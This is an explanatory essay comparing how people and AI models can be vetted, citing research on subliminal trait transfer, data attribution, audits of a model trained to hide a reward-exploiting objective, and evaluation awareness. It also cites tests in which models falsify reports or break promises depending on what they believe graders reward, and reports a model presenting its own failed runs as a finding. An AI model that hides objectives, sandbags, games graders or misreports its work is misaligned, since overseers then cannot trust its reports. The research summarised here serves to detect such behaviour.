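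Nadaf's result comes from a single model, and removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so he may have blocked more than the latent character. His fine-tuning on code also failed to reproduce the known contrast between training on insecure code and training on the same code with an educational purpose. The model misbehaved in 1.8% to 5.2% of answers after the first kind of training and in 4.5% to 8.0% after the second. If the contrast depends on the model, the lesson about implied intent may not apply to every model.

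### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is harder still to trace, because the data shows no sign of the trait. In the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on thousands of these lists. The student then gives "owl" as its favourite animal more often than before.

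In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) considered whether the numbers carry some faint meaning, as they would if a teacher that loved cats wrote more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, which should have masked meaningful associations and weakened the transfer. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. They conclude that accidental connections inside the model play a key role, and that teacher and student must start out nearly identical because they need to share those connections. They also point out that someone who correctly traced a trait to such data would still not see how the two were related.

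*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. Undoing that shift in the student removed over half of the acquired preference. The student doesn't always end up with the same trait, though. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could make its student favour green even more than emerald. In 678 of the paper's 900 comparisons, the probability of some other trait rose more than that of the teacher's own.

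Researchers dispute how general these findings are. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. When they varied the number of added weights, the effect was strongest at intermediate sizes, and it vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student model answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time when tested with the background instructions used in its training, but only 12.9% of the time without them.

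Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning in three open models. So for favourite animals in open language models, the evidence favours Nief's team. Calling the effect an "artifact" may still be too strong. Blank's team found that the underlying shift in activations can occur under full fine-tuning, though more weakly and less consistently, and Cloud and colleagues had shown a version of the effect in small image-recognition networks without LoRA. Cloud's team got its most reliable language-model results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Nief and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI does not reveal its method.

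The dispute matters less to the shop owner than it might seem, because LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services and a firm that adapted a model to her accounts might well have used it. Reading the training examples would not protect her. It would help her more to know which model wrote them, because the transfer works mainly between copies of the same original model.

### Scoring the training examples

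With trillions of words of training text, nobody can find the source of a habit by reading. Data attribution tries to do it by calculation. The aim is to give every training example a score for how much it contributed to a particular piece of behaviour. The obvious way is to leave out one example, train the model again and see what changes, but that would take one full training run for every example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as:

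I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the behaviour to explain, and θ* is the model's weights at the end of training. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L(θ*, z) shows how a small change in each weight would alter the loss on the training example, and ∇L(θ*, z′) does the same for the behaviour. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves around the final weights. Where it curves steeply, removing one example would barely move the weights, because moving them would raise the loss on the other examples. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this. The small T means that the formula multiplies matching entries and adds them up. A positive score means that removing the example would make the model worse at producing the behaviour.

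Suppose, as a toy example, that a model has a single weight, which is its prediction for any taxi fare, and that its loss is half the squared error. Training on fares of £2, £4 and £9 sets the weight to their average, £5. We want to know how much the £9 fare helps the model predict a fare of £8. The gradients are 5 − 9 = −4 for the training example and 5 − 8 = −3 for the prediction, and H is 1, so the score is 12. Dividing by the number of examples gives the predicted increase in loss from removing the £9 fare, which is 4. If we remove it and retrain, the average falls to £3 and the loss on the £8 fare rises from 4.5 to 12.5, an increase of 8. The formula gives the right direction but only half the actual increase, because it calculates the effect of counting an example slightly less in training and assumes that the effect grows in proportion.

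The formula has more serious problems when applied to language models. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody can compute its inverse for a model with billions of weights, and researchers approximate it instead. The formula also assumes that training stopped at a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does. The effect being estimated can vary by chance between training runs, and the effect of removing a group of examples may not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one.

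Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well the approximations work. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They then took cases that the model got right only if it had seen those sentences, and checked whether the approximations gave those sentences the highest scores. In the model trained on the most text, up to 86% of the ten top-scoring examples for phrases such as "There are few cars" had the pattern. For "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30% in that model, though it was higher in models trained on less text. Many of the other examples were related, such as "The boy hurt his knee". An ordinary keyword search did perfectly on the "hurt himself" task. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the method often produced sentences that mentioned Paris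 but not France.

Their largest models were trained on 5.6 billion units of text, far less than a commercial model, but the results for bigger models are not much better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring only 30% to 55% of the time.

Dispositions may be harder to trace than facts. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the habit of admitting that a question has no reliable answer, which would matter to the shop owner. In four open models, they used influence scores to find the fine-tuning examples that seemed to encourage or discourage this habit most. Then they retrained the models after deleting those examples or doubling their weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went the wrong way. But when they kept the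 questions and rewrote the answers to admit ignorance, the models admitted it more often, and the effect was larger than when they rewrote randomly chosen answers. The scores had identified examples where rewriting the answers would have a large effect, but they were a poor guide to how the original answers had affected the models.

A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reports similarly disappointing results. The researchers used several methods to identify the examples responsible for broad habits acquired in fine-tuning. Removing those examples often changed the habits less than removing random ones. One possible reason is that many examples across the whole dataset each contribute a little to such habits. Another is that the habits were already in the model, as Nadaf's latent character seems to have been, and that almost any fine-tuning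 would bring them out.

Attribution methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A developer accused of training on pirated books, or of rewarding flattery, would have an obvious motive to do so.

### Looking for a planted objective

All these methods start from a known habit and look for its source. An auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong has a harder job. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this harder case in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong because the program supposedly gave higher scores for it. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective.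 Four teams who had not been told the objective then tried to discover it.

Three of the four teams succeeded, according to a review of such games in *AuditBench* (2026). The teams used behavioural tests, tools for examining the model's internal workings, and searches of the training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

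This is the best evidence here that knowing where a disposition came from can reveal something that behavior doesn't show. The model behaved normally most of the time and didn't reveal its objective when questioned, but teams with access to its training data still found it. However, there were only four teams, and the one that failed could only question the model and read its answers, so it lacked the weights as well as the data. The data also made the objective unusually easy to find, because Marks and colleagues had planted it partly by training the model on documents that described the scorer's flaws. A team that searched for the right words could find the plan written out. There would be no such documents if a disposition arose by accident, and a search would find nothing if the model acquired it from lists of numbers.

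Like the team that failed, the shop owner can question her model but has neither its weights nor its training data. *AuditBench* describes another game in which this kind of access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Laws that require developers to disclose training data might help her, or at least an auditor she could hire.

### Why a record is not yet an explanation

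Dispositions are easier to trace in models than in people, contrary to what defenders of parity between the two would have liked to find. OpenAI traced a verbal habit to a single reward, but no psychologist could do the same for the bookkeeper's favourite figure of speech. This is partly because models come with better records, but most of the model experiments in this section also depended on repeating the training with one thing changed. Betley and colleagues could keep the code and change its stated purpose, and Sindlinger's team could remove every sentence containing a certain phrase. The closest equivalent in people is comparing twins, but nobody controls what differs between them.

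Rerunning training takes a lot of computing, even for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports that checking its attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours on one specialised processor). Repeating the full training of a leading commercial model would take vastly more, so developers have to repeat a late stage or experiment on a smaller model and hope that the large one behaves the same way. The dispute over LoRA shows the risk, since changing the fine-tuning method was enough to make an effect disappear.

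If the developer of the bookkeeping model suspects that rewarding balanced ledgers taught the model to invent entries, it can train one copy with that reward and another without it, and compare their ledgers. If the invented entries disappear from the second copy, the developer has found a cause, which the training log alone could not show. No one can run this test on the human bookkeeper, because nobody can raise him again without his grandmother. Even for the model, the result covers only the kinds of ledger the developer tried. To know whether the retrained model would admit a mistake in an unfamiliar situation, the developer would need to understand how the training generalises. A full training record doesn't guarantee that understanding, since OpenAI had one and the goblins still spread to users who had never asked for a nerdy assistant.

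## What tests reveal about a person and about a model

An employer who cannot find out how an applicant's character formed can still test the applicant. A shop owner hiring a bookkeeper might give him an hour of sample invoices and ask how he handled awkward moments in his last job. She then uses the results to predict how he will work for years on invoices she has never seen. She could give a model the same test, but what she can conclude depends on how test performance relates to later work. Psychologists have spent about a century measuring that relationship in people.

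### What a short test of a person predicts

A short test can support a broad judgement about a person because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. A bookkeeper who quickly spots a duplicated invoice will probably also cope with a new tax form. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites a review in which general cognitive ability correlated at 0.48 with job knowledge, 0.38 with performance on samples of the work and 0.30 with ratings in structured interviews, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one.

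Ability and personality are only weakly related, with average correlations of around 0.10. A quick bookkeeper is therefore only slightly more likely than a slow one to be conscientious, so the owner needs separate evidence about the bookkeeper's character.

Sackett's team mainly wanted to know how well each selection method predicts job performance. Psychologists call the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance the method's validity, and they usually measure performance by supervisors' ratings. The last column below converts each validity into the chance that the higher-scoring of two random applicants would be the better worker, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

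| Method | Validity | Chance that the higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 60% |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 60% |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.19 | 56% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by fixed rules. An unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. On these figures, it is not much better than chance, though many employers prefer it.

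Psychologists used to think that most of these methods worked better than this. Employers only see the later work of people they hired. If they hired the top half of applicants on some test, the scores of the people hired vary much less than those of all applicants, which makes the test look less predictive than it is. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards, in this case by 67%. But in many studies, researchers tested existing employees, whom the employer had chosen in some other way. Their scores usually vary nearly as much as applicants' scores do, so the right adjustment is under 10%. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier reviews had often applied the large adjustment to both kinds of study. Correcting this reduced one estimate of the correlation for structured interviews from 0.70 to 0.45.

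All these figures are averages. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett's team urges employers to also consider how much validity varies between studies. For example, a structured interview may predict performance well for nurses but poorly for bookkeepers.

### Testing for honesty

Integrity tests cover topics such as attitudes to theft and past misconduct. The 0.31 in the table is the average of two estimates, 0.44 and 0.18, from separate meta-analyses of about 7,000 job applicants each. Sackett and a colleague tried to find out why the results differed but could not, partly because neither meta-analysis gave enough detail to check. Both estimates are also for overall job performance, which a test could predict by identifying who turns up on time, even if it did not predict who steals.

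An applicant can usually tell what an integrity question is meant to measure. In a 2006 meta-analysis of faking, Birkeland and colleagues found that job applicants described themselves as more conscientious and emotionally stable than people with no job at stake did. The tests are still worth something despite faking. Both estimates for integrity tests come from real applicants, who had a reason to fake, so the estimates already include any damage from faking. If nearly everyone exaggerates by a similar amount, the scores rise but the order of the applicants changes little.

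Some tests describe a difficult situation at work and ask people to choose either the response they should give or the one they would give. Sackett and colleagues put the validity of both versions at 0.26. In people, then, knowing the right response correlates with job performance about as closely as claiming that one would give it.

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal when it seemed nobody would find out. The children could change their answers while marking their own tests, exaggerate their results in an athletics contest, or keep coins that came with a puzzle. *Studies in Deceit* (1928) reported that many children cheated in one situation but not in another. Their conduct in any two kinds of test correlated only weakly, at about 0.2. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was less a single trait than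 a collection of habits tied to particular situations.

A weak correlation between single situations is compatible with a fairly stable average. If conduct in any two situations correlates at r, then a person's average conduct in k situations correlates with their average in k others at:

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.2 and ten situations in each group, this comes to 0.71. Conduct in the same ten situations would correlate at only 0.38 with conduct in one new situation. The shop owner could therefore learn a good deal from ten varied tests of honesty about how her bookkeeper will behave over a year of small temptations, but much less about what he will do when a supplier offers him a bribe. Even for people, one observed honest act is weak evidence that the next unobserved act will be honest.

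### Whether an exam means the same for a model

One argument against trusting models was that passing the bar exam, which American lawyers take before they can practise, is weaker evidence of fitness to practise for a model than for a person. This is because abilities cluster in people. A graduate who can apply contract law to an invented dispute can probably also follow what a client is saying, notice that a page is missing and remember what the judge said two days earlier. Examiners designed the exam to separate better law graduates from worse ones, so they left out these abilities, which nearly every candidate who knows enough law has.

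A model may have learned the law without the other abilities that people who pass usually have. Its training text may also have included similar questions, or the same ones. The pass is still useful evidence that the model can answer such questions. But the shop owner can't infer from her experience of people that it has the other abilities.

For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples in which people saw what a model had got right or wrong and judged where else it might succeed. The questions came from 79 tasks in two large benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. People generalised consistently enough that a computer could predict their judgements from the text of the questions.

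The models did not always fit those expectations. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. Suppose the owner will let a model file her taxes only if she is almost certain it will get them right. A weak model soon makes a silly mistake, so she does the taxes herself. A stronger one answers several hard questions about depreciation, so she hands over everything, including a simple form that it gets wrong.

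Current models make far fewer silly mistakes than GPT-4, which is now several generations old, but their abilities are still uneven. The business professor Ethan Mollick had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that it often works at the level of a human expert but is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He adds that the gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer consist of simple errors or invented facts. That may worsen the problem Vafa's team found, because a customer can learn to check a model's arithmetic but will find it hard to watch for a weakness that even an experienced user struggles to describe.

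### Benchmark scores and real work

Models do have something like clusters of ability. A model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually does well at programming too, so the research group Epoch AI can sensibly combine many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. But a model with a higher index score can still be worse at a particular skill. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software engineering alone, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164.

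Epoch has also tried the models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each satisfied 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch tested their successors in the next round, in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two that led the index, met the standard for employees.

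Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that a model can do two-thirds of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A human researcher could make the same mistake with the limit, but most would look into the blank answers before reporting them as a finding. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, and Epoch removed one of these, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt.

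Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores and useful work diverge. Benchmarks often compare models with earlier models rather than with people, and they tend to use tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the benchmark, much as schools coach pupils for a standard exam.

Another test of professional work produced much lower scores. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. Safety filters lowered both scores because they sometimes block work on biology or computer security. When Kan and colleagues left out the fields affected by filters and gave partial credit in law and finance, an OpenAI model still came first. Neither test was designed to show whether bookkeeping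 is more like designing a chart for Epoch or the finance tasks in GDPx, so the shop owner would have to decide that herself.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. For example, a model that refuses a biology task gets the same zero as one that cannot do it. That score is reasonable if the test is meant to measure how useful the model is, but misleading if it is meant to measure how capable the model is. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that many had weaknesses in construct validity because of how they defined a quality, chose tasks to represent it or scored the answers.

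Tests on whole jobs come closer to measuring what a customer wants. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare a model's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best AI agent when the index began. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed this index and two similar benchmarks and warn that even high scores would not show that models could take over a profession, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Each freelance project comes with a brief, for example, whereas much of a bookkeeper's value lies in noticing things that nobody asked about.

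None of this proves that tests work worse for models than for people. An ability test with a validity of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in performance, so two applicants with equal scores often turn out very differently. A fair comparison would need a similar figure for models, and six models from a few companies are too few to provide one. But employers know roughly how far to trust a person's score because there have been decades of follow-up on people who took the tests. Developers often release a model's successor within months, before anyone has followed up the original.

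### Asking a model about itself

Researchers have given language models the same personality questionnaires that employers give applicants. A model will readily rate its agreement with a statement like "I keep my promises," and its ratings often form a coherent profile. The question is whether a model that describes itself as careful works carefully.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han et al., 2025) compared models' answers to questionnaires with their behavior in tasks adapted from psychology. The answers did not reliably predict the behavior, and when the two were related, it was often in a different way than in people. When the researchers instructed models to adopt a personality, the questionnaire answers changed as intended, but behavior changed little or inconsistently.

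People's answers are a weak guide to their conduct too, as the 0.19 for conscientiousness questionnaires shows. Still, a person answering such a questionnaire can remember being late or forgetting birthdays, even if he flatters himself. A model has learned from text how people describe themselves, so it can answer as a conscientious person would without consulting anything about its own past work. It may also know everything an honest bookkeeper should do. In people, such knowledge is modest evidence of good conduct, because those who bother to learn how to do a job properly often do it properly. Nearly every recent model knows the honest answer, so knowing it does little to distinguish one model from another.

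### Knowing that it is a test

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models which of a thousand transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, and the human judges about 92% of the time.

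A model can also be aware of the grader, the program or model that scores its answers. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the report Anthropic published about the model in 2026, a monitor that read the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes. This figure describes training, so it can't be compared directly with the ability to recognise a test, and it depends on how good the monitor is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions this result alongside one from the system card for Claude Fable 5. That model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its surroundings for reward, and this could affect what it did.

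Job applicants always know when they are being interviewed, yet structured interviews are still the best predictor in Sackett's table, so awareness alone doesn't ruin a test. It does little harm to a test of ability, because the employer wants to see the applicant's best work and nobody can balance a difficult ledger just by wanting to impress. Awareness is a bigger problem for a test of honesty, where the employer wants to know how the applicant behaves on an ordinary day. Employers have partly addressed this problem by measuring how well tests work despite it. The estimates for integrity tests, at least, come from real applicants, so they show how well those tests work when people know an employer is judging them.

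The same defence would work for models if researchers had followed enough of them from honesty tests into unsupervised work and compared the results. Without that comparison, an owner has to consider why a model behaves well when it recognises a test. It may behave well whether or not it is being tested, or it may be doing whatever it predicts the grader will reward.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

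Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate those two possibilities. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, someone asked a model for a random odd number, but the request also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4.

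Planting such hints in a request is an unreliable test, because models may be suspicious of them. The researchers instead changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks according to which graders reward a certain style of code, while users prefer the opposite style. They fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on documents that reversed the two preferences. Then they gave both copies the same work and calculated:

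grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the gap is 50 points, so the model tends to follow the grader's preferences. A model that followed its users' preferences would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero. The documents need to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's. If they said only that graders liked the style, a model might adopt it because the graders' approval suggests that users would like it too.

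The team applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to raise capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gaps stayed small when the documents involved no grader and instead set users, developers and an invented European law against one another.

The researchers then tested honesty in the same way. In one test, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it cannot finish the task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The documents for one copy stated that graders reward finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and those for the other copy stated the reverse. Whether the model from late in training was honest depended largely on what its documents stated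 about graders. This effect was much weaker in the model from early in training.

The team checked the method on models whose tendencies were already known. An open OpenAI model had a gap of 33 points on one coding style, and a version trained to cheat for reward had a gap of 86. The team also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on a set of short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. These checks used coding style, so they support the findings about honesty only indirectly. The models from the o3 run were also unfinished, and a released model with safety training may behave differently.

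The result still matters to the shop owner, because a model of this kind resembles a bookkeeper who is honest out of fear of the auditor. It would do well on any honesty test where it expected honesty to score well. More tests of this kind would not help, just as repeating a test does not expose a candidate who always recognises it. She would learn more from seeing what the model does when it expects honesty to lower its score.

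Unlike a bookkeeper, a model can be copied, so a tester can convince one copy that the owner secretly rewards invented entries and then compare the two copies' ledgers. Models also allow other tests that people do not. A model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last, so a tester can send it the same invoice a thousand times and change one detail each time, such as the supplier's name, the amount, or whether an accompanying email mentions an audit. If the model queries a doubtful £9,000 bill when the email mentions an audit and pays it when the email doesn't, the tester has learned that the mention of an audit changes what the model does. An interviewer could not learn this about a bookkeeper, who would wonder why the same invoice kept coming back. Agan and Starr's study of criminal records could vary the details of job applications only by spreading them across thousands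 of employers, so it showed how employers behave on average rather than how any one of them would.

Testers can also examine a model's internal activity while it works, as Anthropic's monitor did. This could reveal that the model had treated an apparently ordinary invoice as part of a test, even if nothing in its answer suggested it. Testers have no comparable method for an applicant, and research on lie detection found that nervousness is little help in telling whether someone is lying.

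These advantages have limits. Varying the details of an invoice reveals only the effects of the details someone thought to vary. If the model's conduct depends on something else, such as how long it has been since anyone last questioned an entry, varying the supplier's name a thousand times won't reveal it. A monitor can also miss things, so the absence of an alert is good evidence only if the monitor has caught similar cases before. Most of these tests also need more access than customers have. The owner can repeat and vary her invoices through an ordinary subscription, but she can't read the internal activity of a model that runs on its developer's computers.

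### Work that can be checked without trusting the worker

Tests matter less when the work itself can be checked, and mathematics is the clearest example. In 2026 an OpenAI model produced a proof on the Yang–Mills problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The problem asks for a rigorous foundation for the kind of theory that physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, and a proof that the theory allows no particles of arbitrarily small mass. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed a version of the proof written for the program Lean, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased.

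Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. The author states the theorem, its definitions and the steps of the argument, and a small program at Lean's core accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from something already proved. The author's expertise and motives don't affect the result, whether the author is a person or a model. If a model had learned to please graders with plausible nonsense, the program would reject it. People can therefore check a model's proof without knowing how the model was trained or how it thought of the proof.

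People still have to decide whether the formal theorem is the one they wanted. If a definition is slightly wrong, Lean may correctly confirm a proof of something easier. Checking this requires expert judgement, and it is reasonable to ask who chose the experts, which in this case was OpenAI. But reading a statement and its definitions is far less work than checking every line of the argument, and other mathematicians can repeat the check.

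An ordinary program can check some of the shop owner's accounts. It can confirm that every column adds up, that each payment matches the bank's records and that no invoice has been paid twice. It can check every entry this way, whoever made it. She should use one, since it would catch many mistakes by the bookkeeper or the model, and most clumsy thefts.

The program would not catch a payment to a supplier who does not exist if the invoice looks right and the sums agree. The ledger does not show whether the supplier is real, so somebody has to ring the supplier or visit the address. Honesty is also hard to define as precisely as a theorem. Rounding a figure may be harmless in a forecast but deceptive in a loan application, depending on what the reader will take it to mean. A check can also come too late, because a wrong payment may already have left the country, whereas a false proof does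 no damage before someone checks it.

Omissions are even harder to catch. A program that checks formal proofs will reject one with a missing step. But if the model notices that a supplier has been overcharging for months and doesn't mention it, each payment will still match its invoice, so a checker will find nothing in the accounts to reject.

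## What a track record supports

Time exposes some things that a check of the accounts misses. If a supplier has been overcharging the shop owner, she may find out when a rival quotes her half the price, and she can then ask why nobody told her. If a year passes without any such discovery, she has learned something about whoever keeps her books. A track record is the observed history of an agent's conduct in real use, as opposed to tests. A good one supports trust under four conditions:

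- The agent is the same one. An accounting firm's forty spotless years say little about a partner who joined last week.
- The circumstances are similar. Someone can be careful with petty cash for a decade and never have faced a temptation worth taking.
- Somebody would have noticed a failure.
- The agent has no reason to behave well only for now, as a bookkeeper would if he were waiting for the owner to stop checking.

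Even when all four hold, the length of the record limits what anyone can conclude from it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a bookkeeper has handled n invoices without a single failure, and each invoice carried the same independent chance of failure, p. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke, we set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

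n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than this, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result called the rule of three.

By this rule, a professional with 3,000 clean cases has a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, and the true rate may be much lower. A model with 3 million clean tasks has an upper limit of 1 in a million, which looks a thousand times better.

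The limit for the model covers all its tasks together, but the owner may care most about a rare kind of task. Suppose that once in 100,000 tasks a supplier offers to split the proceeds of a false invoice. The model's 3 million tasks would include only about 30 such offers. Even if it refused them all, the limit on how often it accepts them would be 3/30, or about 10%. A model that accepted one offer in eleven would still have nearly a 6% chance of refusing all 30. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 would require 3,000 refusals in a row, which would take about 300 million tasks.

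The professional has probably never had such an offer in 3,000 cases, so his record puts no limit on how likely he is to accept one. If his clients trust him to refuse, they must be relying on something else, such as what they know about people in his profession.

A track record supports less when failures can go unnoticed. The shop owner checks one entry in fifty, so after 3,000 entries she has checked 60. If all 60 were correct, the limit on the failure rate is 3/60, or 5%. She can count all 3,000 only for failures she would hear about without checking, such as a missed payment to a supplier, and not for those nobody would report, such as a padded invoice.

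The trials also have to be independent. If most of the model's 3 million tasks were taxi receipts in the same format, they amount to far fewer than 3 million separate tests of how it handles invoices.

### When a clean record outweighs a bad history

Research on former offenders shows how much a good record can make up for a bad start. *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (Blumstein and Nakamura, 2009) follows over 88,000 people for 27 years after their first adult arrest, in New York State in 1980. It focuses on those first arrested at 16, 18 or 20. For each year, it calculates what share of the people with no new arrest so far were then arrested again. This risk was highest in the early years and fell steadily. The table gives the number of years without an arrest before the risk matched the arrest rate among all New Yorkers of the same age.

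| First arrest for | At age 16 | At age 18 | At age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

By this measure, an employer has no reason to prefer a random 30-year-old to a 30-year-old whose only arrest was for burglary at 18. The employer doesn't need to know what led that person to burglary or why they stopped. Many employers set a cut-off, often at seven years. Blumstein and Nakamura knew of no analysis behind the seven-year rule that the US government applied to port workers.

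The comparison is lenient. The general population includes active criminals, and its rate counts arrests rather than people, so one man with four arrests in a year raises it as much as four men with one each. When the two risks met, both were close to 10% a year. Among people with no arrests, the risk was under 3% even at 16. Former offenders' risk came very close to that of people never arrested but was still slightly higher after 20 years. Blumstein and Nakamura therefore also asked how long an employer should wait if he would accept a yearly risk up to five percentage points above that of someone never arrested. For people first arrested at 18, the answer was 4.8 years after a property crime and 8 years after a violent one. These figures are probably too low, because the data left out arrests in other states. The data also can't include unsolved crimes.

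The risk falls partly because people change as they get older, and those who find a stable marriage or job are more likely to give up crime. But it would fall even if nobody changed. If half of a group of 100 former offenders have a 40% chance of arrest each year and the other half have a 2% chance, the average risk is 21% at first. After five years, the police will have arrested nearly all of the higher-risk half and few of the lower-risk half, and the average risk among those never arrested in that time will be about 5%.

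A model whose weights stay fixed doesn't mature with time, so only this sorting effect applies to it. A clean record can still separate good models from bad ones if the bad ones tend to misbehave early.

### Spies who passed the vetting

Some people with access to state secrets hide their disloyalty for a long time. Herbig and Wiskoff studied 150 Americans who had spied against their country in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (2002). According to the History News Network, they found that very few people apply for access to classified information intending to spy. They concluded that agencies should pay more attention to staff they had already cleared and less to new applicants. This implies that most of the spies who held clearances were not yet disloyal when they were vetted, so investigators had no plot to find.

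The later change was often in the person's circumstances. The CIA's *Psychology of Espionage* lists three conditions for becoming a spy: a dysfunctional personality, a state of crisis and an easy opportunity. An investigator might notice the first during vetting, but a crisis may be years away. An officer with fifteen clean years may never have been desperate for money or furious with an employer while knowing someone who would pay for documents. In that case, the officer's record contains no relevant trials to use in the rule of three.

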